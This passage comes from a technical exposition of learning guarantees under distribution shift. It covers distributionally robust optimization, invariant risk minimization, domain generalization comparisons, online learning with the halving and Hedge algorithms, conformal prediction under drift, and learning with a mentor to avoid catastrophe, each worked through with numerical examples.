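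| | Error rate at A | Error rate at B | Risk under P (90/10) | Risk under Q (50/50) | Worst risk over all mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% | 30% |
| Steady classifier | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Ordinary training selects the original classifier because its average error is lower (4.8% against 8%), while DRO selects the steady one because its worst-case error is lower (8% against 30%). DRO would have prevented 80 errors per 1,000 images in the deployment that took place, but it would have caused 32 extra errors per 1,000 if the mixture had stayed at 90/10.

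The result depends on U. If the developers are confident that hospital A will supply at least 80% of the images, the original classifier's worst risk is 7.6%, and DRO selects it too. If they allow for a share as low as 75%, the original classifier's worst risk rises to 9%, and DRO selects the steady classifier instead. The choice switches when the minimum share is 78.6%, and the sample doesn't show whether next year's share will be above or below that figure.

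### Sets defined by distance

Developers may not know which groups matter, so in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) let U contain every distribution within a chosen distance ρ of P. They measure distance by a *divergence*, the average under P of f(w), where w is the importance weight and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If Q equals P, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero.

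One easily interpreted version allows any Q that makes no case more than 1/α times as common as it is under P. The worst risk is then the average loss over the worst-served fraction α of the population.

For example, suppose nine trips in ten take 20 minutes and one in ten takes 30, and a navigation app has to give the same estimate for all of them. The loss is the squared error.

| Smallest share protected, α | Estimate | Average loss | Loss on slow trips |
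|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary training) | 21 minutes | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | 22 minutes | 10 | 64 |
| 20% or less | 25 minutes | 25 | 25 |

The app's developers don't need to know which trips are slow, or even that there are two kinds. Duchi and Namkoong prove a general result of this type for mixtures of populations. As α shrinks, the robust estimate moves from the overall average to the value that minimizes the largest loss in any population.

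In a simulation, they trained classifiers on 100 examples and then gradually rotated the true boundary between the labels. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss when the boundary stayed where it was, and the most cautious version of DRO had the lowest when it moved far.

Training for the worst distribution in U also requires more data. The more extreme the weights that U allows, the more the worst risk depends on a few rare examples. For one of the divergences they tested, halving the gap between the learned predictor and the best one takes about eight times as many examples, rather than the usual four times.

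However, this kind of set can't help the X-ray developers if all errors count equally. The 50/50 mixture makes images from hospital B five times as common, so U includes it only if α is 20% or less. But U then also includes distributions that make every misclassified image five times as common, whichever hospital it came from. With α at 20%, the worst risk is 5 × 4.8% = 24% for the original classifier and 5 × 8% = 40% for the steady one, so DRO chooses the original, as ordinary training does. No other divergence reverses the order, because a divergence doesn't depend on which hospital an image came from, and the worst Q can always put at least as much weight on errors for the predictor that makes more of them. In practice, developers train with losses that count some errors as larger than others, as in the trip example, and DRO can then choose a different predictor from ordinary training.

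### Choosing the set

Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of f and ρ an important open question, but they offer two rules of thumb. Developers can divide their data into five groups by the value they want to predict, hold out a fifth of each group, and pick the f and ρ that give the best performance on the worst group. Or they can tune f and ρ on a small dataset from a population they know the model serves badly. Neither rule extends the guarantee to distributions outside U.

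Choosing U is like writing E, the lift engineers' list of facts about the environment. Engineers who expect the brake to wear can write a range of stopping distances into E instead of a single figure. Developers do the same when they assume that A's share will be between 75% and 100%. This assumption is weaker than Q = P but also more informative, because it specifies which feature may change.

The deployment distribution can still fall outside the set. If a third hospital sends images unlike any in the sample, no mixture of A and B includes them. Neither does any set defined by a divergence of this kind, because such a set, like reweighting, covers only inputs that occur under P. Duchi and Namkoong note that sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, can include new inputs. But the resulting optimization problems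 are computationally hard except in restricted cases.

### Worst groups in neural networks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, object that a set defined by distance can make a model too pessimistic by including implausible distributions. They instead build the set from mixtures of known groups, as in the two-hospital example. Developers have to label the group of each training example, but the model doesn't need group labels after deployment.

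They tested this on three tasks where a misleading clue usually goes with the label. In Waterbirds, the model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it has to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.

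| Accuracy on new examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| DRO, worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| DRO stopped early, worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| DRO stopped early, average | 93.2% | 91.8% | 81.4% |

DRO alone made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. As in Byrd and Lipton's long training runs, the networks could fit every training example. Their training error was then zero in the worst group as well as on average, so a network that minimized one also minimized the other. The networks still did badly on new examples from groups with few training examples.

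Stopping early keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so some training errors remain, and DRO determines how they are distributed across groups. With early stopping but no DRO, accuracy on the worst group in CelebA was 25.0%. Combining the two lowered average accuracy by one to four percentage points compared with ordinary training.

These gains depended on knowing the clue in advance. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they knew the background would mislead a model.

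### Relations that stay fixed

Another approach is to assume that some relation in the data stays the same however much everything else changes, and to try to base predictions on that relation alone. This doesn't limit how far Q can be from P.

Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, gives a causal argument for expecting such relations, using the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the countries, but the temperature at a given altitude is similar in both because the same physical process produces it. The altitude at a given temperature is less stable. If one country has more stations in the mountains, a station in that country with a given temperature is more likely to be at a high altitude.

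Schölkopf generalizes this by treating a distribution as the product of separate mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its causes and can change without changing the others. He hypothesizes that small changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms at a time. Predicting a variable from its direct causes then relies on one mechanism, instead of the several involved in predicting it from its effects.

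Data from a single source often can't show what causes what. For example, European countries with more storks have reportedly had higher birth rates. The figures would look the same if storks brought babies, if babies attracted storks, or if economic development affected both. Data from several sources, which researchers call *environments* or *domains*, can help, because a causal relation should stay the same across sources even when other relations change.

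In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a method called *invariant causal prediction*. It assumes that the label's direct causes produce it in the same way in every environment, while anything else may differ. It then searches for a set of variables that predicts the label with the same distribution of errors in every environment. The original method is limited to linear relations, and the number of sets to search grows exponentially with the number of variables, exceeding a billion for 30 variables. The method also needs variables that can sensibly be causes, unlike the pixels of an X-ray, which don't cause one another.

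### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to extend the idea to images and neural networks. They pointed out that shuffling data before dividing it into training and test samples destroys the evidence about which relations are stable.

Their opening example has three quantities, which could be rainfall, the level of a river and the reading of a gauge, each measured as a difference from its average:

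- rainfall X₁ varies with variance s
- river level Y = X₁ + other influences with variance s
- gauge reading X₂ = Y + an error with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, using data from one environment where s is 10 and another where s is 20. The best rule for the combined data is about 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂. It relies mostly on the gauge, X₂, which is very accurate in both environments. If the gauge later sticks at 100, the rule predicts a level about 94 too high. The rule "Y = X₁" is much less accurate in training, but a broken gauge doesn't affect it.

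DRO over the two environments wouldn't find the rainfall rule, because every mixture of them favors the gauge. Matching the input distributions across the environments would also be a mistake, since the variance of the rainfall itself differs. The rainfall rule is distinctive because it is the best possible use of X₁ in both environments, whereas the best weights for X₁ and X₂ together change with s.

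*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) looks for this property. The model consists of a function Φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier w that predicts from those features. IRM minimizes the total risk over the training environments on the condition that the same w is the best classifier for those features in every environment. This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They minimize

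the sum over environments e of risk_e(f) + λ · (slope of risk_e(w · f) at w = 1)²

where f is the whole model and w is now just a number that multiplies its output. If the slope is zero, scaling the output up or down slightly doesn't reduce the risk in that environment. For the combined rule, the slope is about +0.59 in one environment and −0.59 in the other, so one would prefer smaller predictions and the other larger ones. The only rules of the form aX₁ + bX₂ with a slope of zero in both are "Y = X₁" and "Y = 0", and the risk term rules out the second.

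The premise is that the expected label given its direct causes is the same in every environment. If someone built a dam and the river rose less for the same rainfall, even a rule that predicts the rise from rainfall, its direct cause, would fail.

### The colored digits

The main test of IRM used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then reversed a random quarter of the labels, so that predictions from shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time. They then colored each digit red or green so that the color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

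| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

IRM performed nearly as well as the network that had no access to color, although it was given no information that color was the misleading feature. The result took careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the settings came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight λ of about 91,257, applied only after 190 warm-up steps.

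Other papers had less success with similar tasks. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on two adaptations of its own colored-digit task and found that IRM did no better than ordinary training on either, while training on gray digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the IRM penalty failed in further variants, most clearly when color, rather than the digit, was the stable feature.

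### When invariance across environments misleads

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) give reasons for such failures in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their model has stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and d unstable features, whose relation to the label varies. They assume unlimited data from each of E environments. If the model is linear and E is greater than d, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features. If E is d or less, the predictor that minimizes IRM's objective also uses unstable features.

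Suppose, for example, that an X-ray's brightness and its date stamp are both associated with pneumonia, with strengths 1 and 3 at one hospital and 3 and 1 at another. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a strength of 4 at both hospitals, so it passes the test for invariance. It also improves predictions in training. At a third hospital where the strengths are 1 and 1, the sum has a strength of 2. With data from all three hospitals, no combination of the two features would pass. Images have a great many such features, and developers rarely have data from more hospitals than features.

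Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved that linear IRM succeeds with enough environments. They acknowledged that their condition was pessimistic because the number of environments required grows with the size of the model, but reported that two had often been enough in their experiments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that more environments may not help when the model is nonlinear. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero because it differs from the ideal predictor on only a tiny fraction of training cases. In an environment far enough from every training environment, it relies on the unstable features for nearly every input, and it can be wrong almost every time if their relation to the label is reversed. Developers could prevent this by collecting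 data from environments that cover everything the predictor might encounter, but ordinary training or DRO would then do just as well.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that IRM's objective barely penalizes it. It doesn't prove that training a network will find it, and on the colored digits IRM found a much better predictor. But a developer can't tell from the penalty which kind of predictor training has found.

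### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for *domain generalization*, learning from several environments to predict in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets. Each environment in a dataset served in turn as the unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

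| Accuracy in the unseen environment | Average of seven datasets | Colored digits | Colored digits, settings chosen with test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| DRO over groups | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL (matches feature distributions) | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

CORAL had the highest average, 0.2 points above ordinary training. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, probably because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully.

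The last two columns show how much the results depend on the way the settings are chosen. For the middle column, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, where models that use color do best. IRM's advantage of nearly 12 points appeared only when they chose the settings with data from the test environment, which developers don't have before deployment. A developer who chooses λ in the usual way, by accuracy on held-out training data, is assuming Q = P again.

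According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ordinary training relies on the untestable assumption that Q equals P, and each of the other methods relies on a different untestable assumption about what stays fixed.

### Replies and later comparisons

Defenders of invariance can point out that it has little room to help on most of these datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the environment changes the relation between image and label only in the colored digits. In the other datasets, it changes what the images look like, for instance from photographs to cartoons, but a picture of a dog still has the label "dog". Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted that ordinary training would do well in such cases, because people assign the labels by looking at the images, and do so in much the same way in every environment. They expected invariance to matter more when the label comes from something other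 than the input, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also stress that they didn't refute earlier work, since some methods might gain more from further tuning. They doubt that the datasets are realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons could just label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

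Ordinary training has remained hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its success "a persistent puzzle" and quotes a claim from the same year that ERM++, a more heavily tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent methods on the 2020 benchmark. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the 2020 comparison with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. In *PAPT++* (2026), ordinary training averages 68.9% over five levels of shift, and eight older methods, including DRO over groups, range from 68.6% to 69.2%. But that paper is about learning from a single environment, where methods that compare environments may have little to compare.

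*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* suggests giving the predictor information about the environment when it makes a prediction, which can help when the relation between input and label differs between environments. If the same kind of image means a 20% chance of pneumonia at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, a predictor that doesn't use the hospital must give the same probability at both. Including the hospital as an input lets it give the correct probability at each, but it still has no probability for a hospital absent from its training data.

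### Environments as a sample

Developers can treat environments as draws from a distribution instead of preparing for the worst environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of wildlife cameras, where each camera is an environment with its own background and species. Researchers originally defined domain generalization as achieving a low average risk over such a distribution. The thesis also describes *quantile risk minimization*, which minimizes a chosen quantile of a predictor's risk across the training environments. The 90% quantile, for example, is a level that the risk exceeds in only one environment in ten.

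In this setting, each environment also counts as an example. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) assumes the data are independent but not identically distributed, because examples within an environment share a distribution but each environment has its own. A million X-rays from four hospitals therefore provide many examples of images but only four examples of hospitals.

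The reasoning in the proof for finite classes also applies to hospitals, if the ones in the sample are independent draws. Suppose a classifier meets its target error rate at 90% of all hospitals and fails at the rest. It will pass at all four hospitals in the sample with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the developers had fixed the classifier in advance, they would need 29 hospitals to reduce that probability to 5%. If they were choosing among a million rules and wanted 99% confidence, they would need 185. They also have to set a target that some rule can meet. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) points out that a predictor can meet a stricter target in fewer environments.

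Even with 185 hospitals, the guarantee covers a new one only if it comes from the same distribution of hospitals as the others.

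## Guarantees that assume no fixed distribution

*Online learning*, unlike reweighting, distance bounds and robust training, needs no description of how deployment may differ from training. The learner predicts one case at a time and sees the right answer after each prediction, so it never stops training. An adversary may choose every case after studying all the learner's earlier predictions. Seldin gives spam filtering as an example, because spammers change their messages to get past the filter.

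If the adversary could also choose the answers freely, it could make every prediction wrong. Guarantees for online learning therefore either require that some rule in the class H fits all the answers, or compare the learner's errors with those of the best rule in H.

### The halving algorithm

Suppose H is a finite set of rules, one of which is always right. The *halving algorithm* keeps a list of the rules that have been right about every case so far, and predicts what most of them predict.

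1. The list starts with |H| rules.
2. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong, and it removes them.
3. After m mistakes, at most |H|/2ᵐ rules remain.
4. The perfect rule is never removed, so |H|/2ᵐ is at least 1, and m is at most log₂|H|.

For a class of 2²⁰ rules, the algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes, however many cases it sees. The proof doesn't use probabilities, so the bound still holds if the mixture of hospitals changes.

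No algorithm can guarantee fewer than 20 mistakes on every class of 2^20 rules. Suppose there are 20 kinds of input, and each rule has 20 yes/no settings, one for the label of each kind. If the class contains every combination of settings, an adversary can present each kind once and declare every prediction wrong, and one of the rules will still fit all the answers.

The PAC guarantee for the same class needed 370 examples, after which the developers could stop collecting labels. The halving algorithm needs labels for as long as it is in use, because the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. It might make 19 of them in the first week and the last one ten years later.

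It also needs one rule in H to be right throughout. After a concept shift there may be no such rule, and the algorithm would then eventually remove every rule from its list.

### Weighted experts

When no rule is perfect, the learner can reduce a rule's influence after each error instead of removing it. Researchers call the rules *experts* in this setting. The *Hedge* algorithm gives each of N experts the weight e^(−ηL), where L is the number of errors the expert has made so far and η is a positive number fixed in advance. In each round, it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies that expert's prediction.

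The guarantee limits the algorithm's *regret*, its total number of errors minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Let A be the algorithm's expected number of errors over T rounds, and B the best expert's number of errors.

1. The weights add up to N at the start.
2. If the algorithm has a probability q of erring in some round, experts with a share q of the total weight err in that round. The total is therefore multiplied by the average of e^(−η · error), where the error is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. This average is at most e^(−ηq + η²/8), by the same fact that limited each factor in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality.
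3. After T rounds, the total weight is at most N · e^(−ηA + η²T/8).
4. The total is also at least the best expert's own weight, e^(−ηB).
5. Combining the last two lines and taking logarithms gives A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

expected regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2)

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 152 extra errors. Here η is 0.061, so each error reduces an expert's weight by about 6%.

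Seldin uses a simpler argument to prove a bound twice as large, 303, and explains why no algorithm can improve on the smaller bound when T and N are large. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each expert errs in each round. Any learner will then average 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, but the luckiest of 100 experts will make about 125 fewer. As T and N grow, this gap approaches √((T ln N)/2).

The only probabilities in the guarantee come from the algorithm's own random choices. The adversary must fix each answer before it learns the algorithm's choice. If the choices were predictable, the adversary could make all 10,000 predictions wrong, even though one of the two experts, "always yes" or "always no", would be wrong at most 5,000 times.

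With DRO, the X-ray developers had to choose between the original classifier and the steady one before deployment. If the hospitals later confirm every diagnosis, Hedge can use both classifiers as experts, and its expected number of errors over 10,000 images will be at most 59 more than the better classifier's.

| Errors on 10,000 images | Original classifier | Steady classifier | Hedge (upper limit on expected errors) |
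|---|---|---|---|
| 90% from hospital A throughout | 480 | 800 | 539 |
| First 5,000 from A, the rest from B | 1,600 | 800 | 859 |

The developers don't have to predict the mixture. But regret compares Hedge only with the best single expert for the whole period. In the second row, switching from the original classifier to the steady one after 5,000 images would have led to only 500 errors, and the bound allows 359 more than that. The best expert may also be inaccurate. If the best of 100 experts errs on 40% of 10,000 cases, the bound allows 4,152 errors.

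The comparison also leaves out the learner's effect on later cases. If predictions are performative, regret evaluates the best expert on cases that the learner's own predictions helped produce. Following that expert from the start might have led to different cases.

Hedge also requires the losses of all the experts in each round, including those it didn't follow. Seldin contrasts an investor, who can look up the return on stocks she didn't buy, with a doctor, who sees only the effect of the treatment she gave. Algorithms for the doctor's situation estimate the missing results by importance weighting. They divide the observed loss by the probability of the choice made and record zero for the other options. These estimates are correct on average but vary more, which multiplies Seldin's bound by √N. For 100 treatments and 10,000 patients, the bound rises from 303 to 3,035.

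### Threshold rules and adversaries

Some infinite classes are easy to learn from random examples but impossible against an adversary. One such class is the threshold rules for numbers between 0 and 1, which predict 0 below some point and 1 from there on. A learner with random examples can put its threshold at the smallest example labeled 1, and will then err only between the true threshold and that example. Since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 1%, 90 examples are enough to keep the risk to at most 5% with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution P.

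An adversary can make the same learner, or any other, make a mistake in every round. It starts with the input 1/2 and declares the prediction wrong. If the prediction was 1, the threshold must be above 1/2, and the next input is 3/4. If the prediction was 0, the next input is 1/4. The adversary keeps choosing the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still be. This interval never becomes empty, so some threshold rule fits all the answers.

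The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force while some rule in the class still fits every answer. It is infinite for these threshold rules, although their VC dimension is 1. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) cites Littlestone's 1988 result that a learner can bring its average regret to zero against any adversary exactly when this dimension is finite.

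The adversary needs ever finer distinctions between inputs to keep forcing mistakes. If a measuring device records only three decimal places, there are 1,000 possible inputs and 1,001 different threshold rules, so the halving algorithm makes at most nine mistakes. Each further decimal place adds three or four to this bound.

Restricting the adversary also helps. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Haghtalab and others in which the adversary chooses a distribution for each input instead of the input itself. The distribution may change in every round, but it can't give any region more than 1/σ times the region's probability under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, for example, an interval of length 0.001 can have a probability of at most 10%, so the adversary can't keep placing inputs in a tiny interval around the threshold. A finite VC dimension is then enough for the average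 regret to go to zero.

### Errors that cannot be undone

A regret bound limits the number of errors but not how serious they are. For a spam filter, 152 extra errors in 10,000 messages may be acceptable. But if each extra error had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 22%. Over a million rounds, the bound allows 1,517 extra errors, which is a smaller share of the rounds, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls to about one in four million.

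Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. Most online learning algorithms try everything to see what works, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

A learner that keeps the halving algorithm's list could instead ask an expert before acting whenever the remaining rules disagree. It would never make a mistake, as long as the list included a perfect rule, but it might have to ask up to |H| − 1 questions. Suppose one rule classifies every radar signal as harmless, and each of the others classifies a different single signal as an attack. Each answer of "no attack" eliminates only one rule, so with a million possible signals the learner might ask a million times.

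In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the learner can ask a mentor what to do in the current situation. The learner's payoff in each round is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these payoffs is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. This regret is never more than 1, so its average per round would go to zero however badly the learner did. The goal is therefore for the total regret to go to zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

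The paper proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, there is an algorithm whose total regret and rate of questions both go to zero. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs satisfy the limit on concentration. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea. Its agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in the others.

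Instead of a fixed distribution, these results assume that a competent mentor is available in time and that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues formalize the second assumption by requiring that using the mentor's action for one input on another reduces safety by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

This requires the inputs to include everything that determines whether a situation is dangerous. The people who doubted the alarm from Thule knew that Khrushchev was in New York, which the radar signal could not have shown. A learner that judged similarity by the signal alone might have treated the moon's echo as familiar and not asked for help.

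### Coverage from exchangeability

*Conformal prediction* turns each prediction of a trained model into a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. It assumes exchangeability rather than a fixed distribution.

Suppose the developers of a navigation app keep 99 trips out of its training data. They calculate how far off the app's estimate was for each trip and sort these errors by size. The 90th smallest error is 8 minutes, so for every new trip the app displays its estimate plus or minus 8 minutes.

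If every ordering of the new trip and the 99 old ones is equally likely, the new trip's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving aside ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so at most 8 minutes. In general, with n trips set aside and a permitted miss rate α, the developers use the error whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

This *split* version of the method doesn't require an accurate model or a hypothesis class that contains a good rule, though a bad model leads to wide ranges. The *full* version doesn't set any data aside, but it retrains the model for every candidate answer, which usually takes far more computation.

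Replacing exchangeability with the stronger i.i.d. assumption can narrow the ranges only slightly, as implied by a result of Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman that Vovk reviews. Any method of this kind that is valid for i.i.d. data can be turned into a conformal one with little loss of precision.

The 90% is an average over all trips. If one trip in ten is on icy roads, the range could cover every ordinary trip and miss every icy one. If the company launches the app in a new city, the new trips are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the argument about ranks fails.

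### Coverage when the data drift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much coverage is lost when exchangeability fails. Their method gives the i-th old case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually larger for more recent cases, and the new case a weight of 1. The range extends to the error at which the weights of the old cases, added up from the smallest error, reach a share 1 − α of the total. They prove that

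lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after the new case and the i-th case change places. If the data are exchangeable, swapping makes no difference and no coverage is lost. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

Suppose the app records one trip a day and the distribution of trips moves by at most 0.1 percentage points a day. A trip from k days ago then has a dᵢ of at most 0.2k points. With equal weights on the last 1,000 days, the bound on lost coverage is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. If each day's weight is 5% lower than the next day's, the bound is 3.8 points, so ranges with a 90% target have at least 86.2% coverage. But about half of the weight on past trips then falls on the last two weeks, so the ranges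 depend on few trips and are less stable.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on records of electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it.

The developers must fix the weights without looking at the data, and they usually can't measure the distances. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes the weighted sum is small. In the example, somebody has to justify a claim about how fast the world drifts. Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version that counts only changes in the sequence of errors, so a change in the color of the cars wouldn't matter if the model ignores color. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) connects the same distances between original and swapped data to permutation tests,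 which evaluate a result by comparing it with results from reshuffled data.

Earlier, in 2019, Tibshirani and others used importance weights to correct coverage for covariate shift. Their method can handle large shifts, but its users must know the weights or estimate them accurately. Barber and colleagues' method needs no description of the shift, but its bound is useful only if the change is small for the cases the method weights most heavily.

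### Adjusting the range after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method adjusts the ranges after every prediction. Let α be the desired miss rate and αₜ the miss rate the algorithm uses to calculate the range at step t. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the range missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next range wider. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

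The proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next prediction can't miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next prediction must miss and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the total change in αₜ equals γ times the difference between the desired and actual numbers of misses. Since the total change is limited, so is this difference:

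|actual miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

If α₁ is also 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 steps, the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%, even if an adversary chose all the data. After 1,000 steps, the bound allows a miss rate as high as 28.1%. A larger γ gives a tighter bound but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. Its coverage over two-year periods stayed close to the target for every stock, while that of a version with a fixed αₜ sometimes fell far below it, as for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 American counties, arranged by time zone to imitate the order of results on election night. The fixed version's coverage fell whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive version's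 stayed near 90%.

The bound applies only to the average over a long period. Measuring the errors on the stocks in absolute terms, instead of relative to the predicted volatility, made the adaptive method's coverage swing much further from 90% over two-year periods, although the long-run bound still held. A forecaster could achieve 90% coverage by answering "any value" on nine days out of every ten and giving an empty range on the tenth. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the long-run guarantee weaker than the ones for nearly exchangeable data, but notes that those can't handle arbitrary, unknown shifts.

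The method needs the right answer after every step. Gibbs and Candès leave open what to do when answers arrive late or in large batches, such as when a hospital confirms its diagnoses months later. Like Hedge, the method treats every miss alike, so it can't guard against a single miss that does irreparable harm.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) looks for the weakest assumption that allows learning. He reasons that anyone who tries to learn something has already assumed that it can be learned. The best learning method would therefore succeed on every data source for which some method succeeds.

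He defines success as an average error that goes to zero as the learner sees more examples, whatever fixed function determines the labels. Some sources make this impossible. If the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each appearing once, the labels seen so far carry no information about the next one, because the function could assign it any label. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, a learner can succeed by memorizing their labels, even when an adversary chooses the order, because eventually every input that will ever appear has appeared.

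Whether a method of the kind Hanneke wants exists depends on what the learner can observe after training:

| What the learner observes after training | Is there a method that succeeds whenever any method can? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| New inputs without labels | Yes |
| New inputs and their labels | Hanneke left this open |

The same sources of data allow learning in the first two cases. But when the learner can't see the later inputs, no single method works for all of those sources, so the developers would have to know more about the source to choose the right method. When the learner also gets the later labels, as in online learning, strictly more sources allow learning.

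These results place almost no restrictions on the inputs, but they require a single fixed function to determine the labels without noise, which rules out concept shift. They also concern only the long run and don't bound how long learning takes. With finitely many inputs, for example, an adversary could hold one back for a million rounds and then present it in every round after that.

Hanneke also argues that no statistical test can reliably determine, even with unlimited data, whether a source allows learning. Developers therefore have to assume that it does.
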